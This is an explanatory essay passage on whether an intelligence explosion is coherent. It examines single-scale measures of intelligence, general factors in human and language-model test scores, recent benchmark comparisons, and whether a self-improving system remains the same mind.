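Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the most developed recent case against a single scale. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which greatly exceed humans in some areas and fall far below them in others. Schneider argued that AI might therefore never pass through a broadly humanlike stage as it improves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the general phenomenon "strange intelligence" and expect AI to have an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Even within one domain, it may give brilliant answers and also make mistakes that hardly any human would. An image classifier that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle looks stupid to us, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they are subject to optical illusions.

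They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are an enormous number of both, and they see no way to sort and weigh them all that isn't arbitrary. A graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time, and they point out that if levels of intelligence can't be put in a linear order, whatever is growing exponentially on the graph can't be intelligence.

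Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that systems with some remaining weaknesses are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually everything. Their reason is that AI has a different architecture from ours. This argument is weaker than the one about weights. A different architecture makes an uneven profile likely, but a very uneven profile can still be above the human level everywhere. Ada, Ben and Cleo would lose every event to someone with marks of 10, 30 and 12, even though that person's marks are uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure, so they do not think that all comparisons between minds are arbitrary.

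The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised the single-scale objection against Bostrom. He attributed to Bostrom the view that intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that this was stronger than anything Bostrom had claimed.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares concede in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that it isn't one, and that more intelligence may not always translate into more power. But they observe that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still a clear gap between chimpanzees and humans, who went to the Moon. They argue that a similar gap could open between humans and AI, whether or not anyone can put a number on it.

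The comparison succeeds as a reply to Kelly. The squirrel shows that humans don't strictly dominate other animals, but being better at remembering acorns has not helped squirrels much. There is good reason to give more weight here to the abilities that let one species control what happens to another. However, the comparison doesn't support the rest of the singularity argument. Chimpanzees did not design humans, and one large gap between two species is no evidence that a system on the more intelligent side can create another gap of the same size.

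### Choosing the weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists all types of mental task, gives each a weight, and computes an overall score. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score. It is unclear, for example, whether vision belongs in the same score as solving verbal puzzles. Vision takes extremely complex processing, and much AI research has been about it. Leaving it out would exclude a large part of what human brains do.

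*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that defining intelligence can never be a purely technical choice. When we call behaviour intelligent, we partly describe it and partly approve of it, as when we call someone healthy, so any definition includes a judgment about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work", which leaves out work that nobody pays for. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A system could easily meet one of these standards and fail the other.

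This is not a problem for someone who predicts an explosion, as long as they use the same weights throughout. They can choose the abilities they care about and argue about those, which is how Chalmers answered Dennett's complaint that any measure devised by humans would be too human-centred. But if they show that machines can improve themselves on a score made up mostly of programming, they cannot conclude from this that the machines will become superintelligent on a score that includes political judgment.

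Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to find weights that favour no species. In 2007 they defined the *universal intelligence* of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E.

The parts of the formula are as follows:

- π is the agent, which one can think of as a complete rule for choosing what to do next given everything that has happened so far.
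- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. It could be a game of chess, a maze or a stock market.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments have short programs.
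- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

An agent is therefore intelligent if it does well in many environments, with simple ones counting most. Oldenburg and colleagues cite this as a clear case of realism, because adding up the rewards assumes that all environments are comparable. No procedure can calculate K exactly for every environment, so one can only approximate the score.

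The more serious objection is that the ranking of agents can depend on the language in which the programs are written. The length of the shortest program depends on which commands the language has, and Legg and Hutter have to choose a language, or more precisely a *reference machine* that runs the programs. Suppose one agent always wins at chess and is useless in mazes, while another always solves mazes and is useless at chess. In a language with convenient commands for board games, chess might take 10 bits and the maze 20, which gives chess about a thousand times the weight. In a language with convenient commands for corridors and walls, the numbers could be reversed, which would also reverse the ranking of the two agents.

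Changing the language can change the weights greatly, despite the standard reassurance that program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always add a translator. Length appears in an exponent here, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective, because the choice of reference machine can make almost any agent look good or bad.

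The same paper also considers ranking agents without weights, and shows that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, someone can write an environment that leads up to that situation and then rewards only what the first agent does, and another that rewards only what the second does. Even the machine that Good described would lose to a far less capable agent in an environment designed to reward that agent's mistakes. Dominance is therefore informative for a limited list of abilities, but it can't rank agents across all computable environments.

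### The no-free-lunch theorem and the argument over "general" intelligence

People who argue against general intelligence often cite a better-known result, the no-free-lunch theorem, but they usually overstate it. David Wolpert proved a version for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for optimization in 1997. In the learning version, all learning methods are equally good on average at predicting unseen cases if every possible way those cases could turn out is given equal weight.

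A small example shows why. A learner sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. One method guesses that the third digit will repeat the second, and another guesses that it will differ. Each of the four possible openings can be followed by either a repeat or a change, so each method is right in exactly four of the eight possible sequences, as is any other method.

The theorem's result depends on giving all possible sequences equal weight, and nearly all long sequences are patternless noise. In a world where things tend to stay as they are, the first method does much better. The theorem implies that a system can be better at some kinds of problem only by being worse at others, but those others may be ones that nobody will ever face. It therefore doesn't rule out one system being smarter than another in the world we live in. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the theorem by giving simple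 environments more weight, which in effect assumes that the world has patterns.

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialized and seem general to themselves only because they can't conceive of most of the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some extent because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are general in the sense that their architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

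LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said they would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He gave the example of the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. A brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of these.

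LeCun is right about the share, but it would be vanishingly small for any physical machine, so the calculation doesn't distinguish humans from AI or one AI from another. Neither man's position settles whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Even if humans are specialists, a machine could be a better specialist at the same things. Kelly makes a similar mistake when he appeals to the engineering principle that one can't optimize every dimension at once. A machine that does everything may well lose to dedicated machines at each task, but it only has to beat humans to be superhuman.

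### Ranks without units

Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, thought that Chalmers had not addressed what it could mean for intelligence to explode. Part of the difficulty remains even if all the problems about weights can be solved and every system has a place in a single ranking. The ranking would let us say that one system is smarter than another, but we would also need a unit of intelligence to say that it is ten per cent smarter.

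Suppose one examiner gives four generations of machines scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16. A second reports the base-2 logarithm of each score, which is the power to which 2 must be raised to get that score. A third takes the logarithm of the logarithm.

| Generation | Score | Logarithm | Logarithm of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

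The three examiners are describing the same machines, and they always agree about which one is better. But one reports gains that double each time, another reports steady gains of 1, and the third reports shrinking gains.

Chalmers relies most on the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in design ability. Whether the thesis is true depends on how intelligence is scored. On the original scores, every machine can create one that scores twice as much as itself. Generation 2 scores twice as much as generation 1 (4 against 2), and its successor scores twice as much as generation 1's successor (8 against 4), so design ability increases in proportion to intelligence. On the logarithmic scale, generation 2 still scores twice as much as generation 1 (2 against 1), but its successor scores only one and a half times as much as generation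 1's successor (3 against 2). Design ability then increases less than proportionately, so the thesis is false on this scale.

Chalmers concedes that this kind of rescaling would defeat his argument, so he admits only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive idea of intelligence. But our intuitions are much firmer about order than about distance. Chalmers defines AI++ as being as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and our intuitions about mice don't settle whether that distance is a difference or a ratio. Suppose the mouse scores 1 and the human scores 1,000. If the distance is a difference, AI++ begins at 1,999, and a machine twice as intelligent as the human has already passed it. If it is a ratio, AI++ begins at a million, which would take ten doublings.

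The choice of scale also affects how people read real evidence. Kelly asked Kurzweil for proof that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that intelligence is a hierarchy of levels and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last, so exponential growth in computation and complexity adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly took this to be nearly the opposite of an explosion. But counting levels is like taking the logarithm of the complexity behind them, so the two would first have to settle whether levels or complexity is the right measure of intelligence. Kelly also claims that AI is not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. But he says elsewhere in the essay that there is no metric for smartness, and if that is right, his claim has no more meaning than the one he is denying.

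Chess has a proper metric, the Elo rating, but according to another Princeton CITP post, the best programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The post also considers the possibility that designing machines is like chess in this respect. If a machine's rate of improvement were proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after a time T would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion.

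The post calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. A program whose rating rises in a straight line therefore has exponentially growing odds of beating a fixed opponent. The last thirty years of progress can correctly be described as linear in rating or exponential in odds, but neither description shows how much a better designer would contribute to the next round of design, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

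Ratios of intelligence can also sound absurd even when no one can say what is wrong with them. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent. That seems far too much, but it would be hard to describe what a machine with that much more intelligence than a 1972 computer should be able to do.

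The prediction of a singularity can be stated without units if it names a specific achievement instead of a distance. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that could accomplish in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. "Within a century, machines will have built such a being" is a definite prediction. Rescaling doesn't affect it, because a chain of machines that reaches this level on one scale also reaches it on every other scale that ranks minds in the same order.

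The argument *for* the prediction is harder to repair. A defender could drop the proportions and claim only that every machine can create a better one, which needs no units either. But without Chalmers' minimum step, the chain might never reach the being he describes, just as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never reaches 1. To rule this out, the defender has to claim that the improvements do not become too small, which requires a scale for comparing their sizes.

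## Whether abilities rise together in people and in AI systems

Chalmers' general argument depends on H, an ability we care about, rising along with G, a self-amplifying capacity. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how strongly people's mental abilities correlate. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same statistical methods to language models.

### The general factor in people

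In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests. Psychologists call it the positive manifold, meaning that the correlations between tests are all above 0. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.

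Spearman's explanation was a general factor, g. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is

score = λ × g + s

Here g is the person's level on the general factor. The loading, λ, is how strongly the test depends on g, and s covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If all the scores have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and the square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that g accounts for. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.48, and g accounts for 64% of the variance in the first and 36% in the second.

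*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) estimates that a general factor explains 40 to 60% of the variance across a whole battery of human tests. About half of the variance is therefore specific to particular tests or groups of tests, so many people are good with words and bad with shapes.

The correlations are about as well established as anything in psychology, but their cause is disputed. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that they could arise without any general factor. Suppose the brain has 1,000 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, half of what each one uses, so they correlate at about 0.5. If a large group took ten such tests, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) would account for about 55% of the variance. This is close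 to the real figure, even though Thomson's model has no general factor.

Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, and that knowledge makes new words easier to learn. In their model, each ability settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. If two abilities each have a limit of 10 and gain half the level of the other, both settle at 20, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. If better teaching raises only the first limit, to 14, the first ability settles at about 25.3, and the second rises to about 22.7 without being taught.

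The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that the discovery of g was inevitable. If all the correlations in a table are positive, the algebra always produces a first component with a positive weight on every test. Test designers also tend to keep tests that correlate with the existing ones and discard the rest. Shalizi is right that extracting g adds no evidence beyond the correlations. But the algebra doesn't make the correlations positive, and selection by designers probably doesn't fully explain why they are. Louis Thurstone tried to measure several separate "primary" abilities in the 1930s, and people's scores on those also correlated.

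These explanations fit the same correlations but predict different results when one ability improves. If g is a real common cause, anything that raises it raises every ability. On Thomson's account, training on one task helps with another only if the two share processes. On the mutual-reinforcement account, a gain in one ability leads to gains in others.

An intelligence explosion would be a change over time, and the best-known rise in human IQ scores was very uneven. James Flynn reported in *What Is Intelligence?* (2007) that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 IQ points on a test in which they said how two things are alike, but only about 2 on arithmetic. Children who were good at one of these tests still tended to be good at the other. So abilities can correlate strongly across people at one time without rising together from one generation to the next.

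### One dominant dimension in language-model scores

The early results for AI are dated because they concern models from 2024 or before. Burnell and colleagues wrote in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) that such studies had only just become feasible, because there had been too few capable language models to compare. They analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance the tests shared and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. It also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

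In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. They also found a second factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but with diminishing returns, and size explained only about a quarter of the differences. In the paper's subtitle, Ilić and Gignac ask whether the factor indicates general intelligence or "achievement", meaning what has been learned. The distinction matters because a model trained on more history and mathematics will do better at both, just as a pupil from a better school will, even if learning history does nothing for mathematics.

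*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reached a similar result using roughly a hundred public models. The first principal component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within a family of models built in the same way, scores on these components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. One common cause of better scores on most tests therefore lies outside the models, in how much developers spend on training. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in Danish, with a first component that explained 75% of the variance across eight tests.

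Newer studies agree that a single factor explains most of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Only that factor was larger than random data of the same shape would produce, a check called parallel analysis. The researchers attributed this result partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

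*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports an even higher share, 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. With so few benchmarks, the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Over a slightly larger set, the correlation was just 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing code, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure.

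The method of analysis also affects the answer. In *One Capability or Many* (2026), the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. The paper points out that a principal component absorbs some of each benchmark's noise along with what the benchmarks share, so such figures tend to overstate the common part. A standard criterion for choosing the number of factors preferred four on the same data, because it favors any factor that improves the fit, however little that factor explains. If an analyst requires the factors to be uncorrelated, the calculation spreads the shared variance over all of them and the general factor seems to disappear. Some of the disagreement between one-factor and three-factor studies may come from choices like these. The *ADELE technical blog*, from an AI evaluation project, attributes the disagreement to inadequate samples of tests. Psychologists took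 decades to assemble a set that covers human abilities reasonably well, and AI may need a different set.

Release dates cause a more serious problem. Here are invented scores for six models, two from each year.

| Year | Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | F | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between coding and mathematics is 0.92, and the first principal component explains 96% of the variance. Yet within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics. The overall correlation is high only because developers improved both abilities from year to year.

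### Epoch's capability index and what it leaves out

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has taken every test, so Epoch uses the models that took several of them to work out how difficult the benchmarks are relative to one another. In simplified form, the expected score is

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

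where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope says how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as "an abstract number", which is fair, because the units come from the statistical model and have no meaning outside it.

A single number predicts most of an AI model's benchmark scores well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But Epoch warns that the spread of release dates inflates these figures. One of its data series runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Epoch expects benchmarks to agree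 less when all the models come from a short period.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how AI models' scores vary beyond the main dimension. The first principal component captured about half the variance, less than in the studies with fewer benchmarks. A second, much smaller component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models. Many of the benchmark scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the scores of similar models, which could make the data look tidier than they are.

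Anthropic concentrated on getting its models to write software with little supervision. The models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result, so the benefits of that work seem to have had limits.

Epoch uses this finding to compare two possible explanations of the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. That spending is also inconclusive, because training on such data might help with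 other tasks too.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

Individual models can differ greatly even when one dimension explains most of the variance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. The first row of the table below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the other rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

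| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, both at "high" reasoning effort | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 73.2% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 61.2 | 63.1 |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation says humans can solve every game. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. Astra was far ahead of Opus 5 on the games but behind it on the exam, so neither model was better at both. Opus 5 had a slightly higher combined score, despite Astra's big leads on some tests.

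OpenAI's launch page lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 30.2% for Opus 5, but the two scores come from different harnesses, the software through which a model takes the test. ARC Prize got 99.9% with a harness that preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Its standard harness, which it uses to compare companies' models on equal terms, lets a model keep only the notes it writes. With that harness, Astra scored 54.8% at high effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, so the fairest comparison is 54.8% with 30.2%, though the two companies' "high" settings may use different amounts of computation.

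A low score can be misleading, as it was for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that a model which had proved a longstanding mathematical conjecture did so badly at puzzle games. The news site The Decoder reported that the model scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. Some of the gap between its mathematics and its game-playing therefore arose because it could not remember its earlier reasoning.

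The result on Humanity's Last Exam is less secure than the one on ARC-AGI-3, because the lead is only 6.4 points and tools can change a score by more than that. *Humanity's Last Exam* summarizes Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids. If the two companies gave their models different tools, that could explain Opus 5's lead. But OpenAI had no reason to publish a comparison that made its new model look worse than it was.

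Newer models show a similar split. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026 with a score of 65. But when Artificial Analysis had models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot, Fable 5.2 scored only 57.5, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine models tested got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, but none got it to put a single piece of laundry into a washing machine.

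### Correlation and the requirement that G tracks H

A correlation between abilities across models describes how existing models differ, but it doesn't show what would happen to one model if someone improved a single ability. Similarly, taller people weigh more on average, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller.

Most of the models in these studies are also neural networks of the same broad design, trained on similar text by companies that want one product to do many things. Epoch contrasts them with AlphaGo, which played go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else. If half the systems in a sample were like AlphaGo, the general factor would shrink or vanish. The correlations we have are therefore poor evidence about machines with a different design or machines improved for only one purpose.

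Training experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers change one thing and then measure others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues first examined more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried the gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, also improved elsewhere, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities. Whether a gain spreads can therefore depend on the training method as well as the ability, and both of Epoch's worlds may be partly accurate.

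A correlation between G and H, however strong, is not enough for the argument. Strict tracking fails if there is even one exception, and a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with many. Loose tracking is a claim about what a high enough G guarantees, and no sample of existing models can establish it, because it concerns systems far beyond any of them. In the earlier example where H never passes 10, loose tracking fails even though the rank correlation between G and H is a perfect 1.

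The unevenness of today's models does not refute tracking either. Chalmers requires it only along a chain of successors, and Astra is not a successor of Opus 5. A defender can also point out that the leading models of 2026 beat those of 2023 at nearly everything. But that would also happen in a contingent world, where broad progress depends on developers continuing to pay for every ability. Epoch expects such progress there only as long as growth and investment last. Machines that chose their successors for skill at AI research alone would have no customers asking for better legal advice or poems, and the abilities that now rise together might stop doing so.

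Chalmers' fallback, which requires G to track only the ability to *create* systems with H, helps with this. Even if skill at AI research brought no skill at medicine, a better AI researcher could presumably build a better medical system when asked to. But someone would have to ask, and the researcher would need something to train the system on. A machine learning mathematics gets feedback quickly because a computer can check a proof in minutes, but one learning which treatments prolong life may have to wait years for trial results, however good its designer is.

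## What counts as the same system improving itself

A machine that builds a better medical system has not learned any medicine itself. Yet popular accounts of an intelligence explosion usually describe a single mind that keeps making itself cleverer. That picture invites an objection that doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence:

1. An intelligence explosion requires one mind to make itself vastly more intelligent.
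2. So great a change would replace the mind with a different one.
3. Therefore no mind can make itself vastly more intelligent, and an intelligence explosion is impossible.

If both premises were true, an intelligence explosion would be incoherent, like a married bachelor, and no advance in computing could bring it about.

### Creators and creations

The objection does not apply to the arguments of Good and Chalmers, in which machines design other machines and need not change themselves. In Chalmers' chain, AI₁ and AI₂ could run side by side. In his reply to critics, Chalmers changed "machines" in his definition to "systems" to allow for an explosion among enhanced humans. Neither version requires the first member of the chain to survive until the last, because each member can be more intelligent than the one before without any of them changing itself.

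The objection does apply to Yudkowsky's seed AI, which repeatedly rewrites its own code. If each major rewrite ended one mind and started another, the computer would contain a series of short-lived minds instead of one long-lived mind. But each program would be just as capable under either description, and just as able to write the next one. So even if the objection succeeds, it changes how we should describe the process without stopping it.

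Survival still matters for other reasons. A system might care whether it will exist next week, and people who made an agreement with it will want to know whether the agreement binds the system they meet a year later.

### When a change replaces a mind

Two new copies of a novel are qualitatively identical because they have the same properties, but they are two objects. A woman of fifty is numerically identical to the girl she was at five because they are one person, though they share few properties. "A different mind" can therefore mean a mind with different properties or a second mind. Becoming vastly more intelligent gives a mind different properties, but the objection requires it to produce a second mind. The size of the change doesn't settle whether it does, since a newborn may grow up to be a professor of mathematics and we still consider them the same person.

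Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Bodily continuity is a good criterion for animals but a poor one for a program that can move between computers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used psychological relations instead. Two stages of a life are *connected* by direct links, as when someone remembers an experience, carries out an intention or keeps a belief. They are psychologically *continuous* if overlapping chains of strong connections join them. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually fades over time, but continuity can hold across a chain of any length.

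Suppose that in each round of improvement, a system becomes 10% more capable and keeps a random 90% of its memories, aims and traits.

| Rounds | Capability | Share of the original memories, aims and traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 7 | 1.9 | 48% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 12% |
| 49 | 107 | 0.6% |

Every version is strongly connected to the one before it, so the last version is continuous with the first. But by the time the system is a hundred times as capable, almost nothing of the original is left. Someone who thinks continuity is enough will say that one mind has become vastly smarter, while someone who requires direct connections will say that the original mind gradually ceased to exist, though no single round ended it. Even on this stricter view, the mind ended because it lost its memories and aims, not because it became more capable. A system that kept everything and only added to it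 would be as closely connected to its first version after 49 rounds as after one.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has proposed a way to measure this for AI. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, treats a system's identity as a pattern made up of pieces of information, and asks how much of the pattern a later system carries. Rare pieces count for more than common ones. If the pieces are independent, the formula is

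connectedness = (1/H) × Σ h/n

where H is the size of the whole original pattern, h is the size of a piece that the later system has kept, and n is the number of active systems that have that piece.

Suppose a system's pattern consists of 80 units of general knowledge, which seven other systems also have, and 20 units of private memories. Its developer switches it off and starts an upgraded version that has kept everything. Eight systems now share the general knowledge, so the upgrade scores (80/8 + 20)/100, or 0.3. If the upgrade has lost the private memories, it scores only 0.1, the same as each of the seven unrelated systems. By this measure, replacing the original with any of them would have preserved just as much of it. Hendrycks accordingly calls an update growth if it preserves character and memories, and destruction followed by replacement if it overwrites them. New abilities don't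 lower the score, because the formula measures only how much of the old pattern remains.

Oddly, this measure makes a system less connected to its own past whenever a stranger learns the same facts. Hendrycks accepts that there may be better formulas. But any measure that compares a later system with the old pattern in this way will count against the claim that a great gain in intelligence is enough to replace a mind.

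Copying raises a different problem. Suppose a company copies a program, A, onto two computers and deletes the original. A can't be numerically identical to both copies, because then the copies would be identical to each other, and they are two programs that can hold two different conversations. Yet each copy is as continuous with A as a single copy would have been. Parfit concluded that numerical identity is not what matters in survival, and Chalmers likewise suggests that a person who split in two might survive in a way that falls short of identity but preserves much of what we care about in identity.

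*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) shows why even a clever definition will not pick out the real successor in such a case. If two descendants are interchangeable in every respect that a criterion uses, the criterion must give them the same status. Choosing one requires an outside fact, such as which copy the company registered under the old name. An intelligence explosion could proceed without that choice, because both copies could keep designing better machines.

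The closest thing to a formal defence of the claim that self-improvement destroys the self comes from the quantum computing researcher Elija Perrier. When one part of a system changes another, something usually stays fixed that lets us recognize the system afterwards. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026), Perrier asks what happens if the system can change that too. In his algebra, an update U turns one state of the system into another, and a projector Π keeps the part of a state that matters for identity and discards the rest. The update preserves identity by this standard if the order in which U and Π are applied never affects the result.

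For example, suppose the numbers (3, 5) represent a system's character and skill, and Π keeps the character and sets the skill to 0. An update that doubles the skill gives (3, 10), which Π turns into (3, 0). Applying Π first also gives (3, 0), so the order makes no difference. By contrast, an update that adds the skill to the character gives (8, 5), which Π turns into (8, 0). Applying Π first gives (3, 0), which the update leaves unchanged. The results differ, so this update does not preserve identity. If a system's operations leave no such standard intact, Perrier says, it remains the same system only relative to what an observer chooses to hold fixed.

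An update can pass this test even if it completely reverses the system's character. One that turned a character of 3 into −3 would pass, since the order still makes no difference. Perrier also points out that ordinary software gets its persistence from outside, through version control and institutional records. A company with good records could therefore still trace which program came from which, even if a program had rewritten itself completely. He concludes that strong self-modification "may undermine" a lasting identity, but he doesn't claim that it would make the system less capable.

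### Learning, uploading and better tools

A child who learns is the clearest example of a single mind improving. The child keeps the same body and brain, along with many memories and habits, while gaining knowledge and skill. Learning is even somewhat recursive, since a child who can read can learn more from books. But children don't design their own brains, and they depend heavily on teachers and on books other people wrote. Childhood learning therefore shows that a mind can improve greatly and remain the same mind, but not that it could improve without limit or on its own.

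Adults might one day go further by uploading their minds to a computer. Chalmers thinks a person would be at least as likely to survive having their neurons replaced one at a time as having their brain scanned, destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that the second method would make a person jump from one place to another without passing through the points between. Chalmers answers that universities and databases can move like that. In his 2014 essay on uploading, Pigliucci is much more sceptical, and argues that the result would be a copy and the procedure an elaborate form of suicide. Even if he is right, the copy could still do research, so his objection is a reason to refuse uploading but not a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Uploading alone also wouldn't make anyone cleverer. The gains would have to come from later changes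 to the uploaded mind, and large enough changes would raise the same questions about survival.

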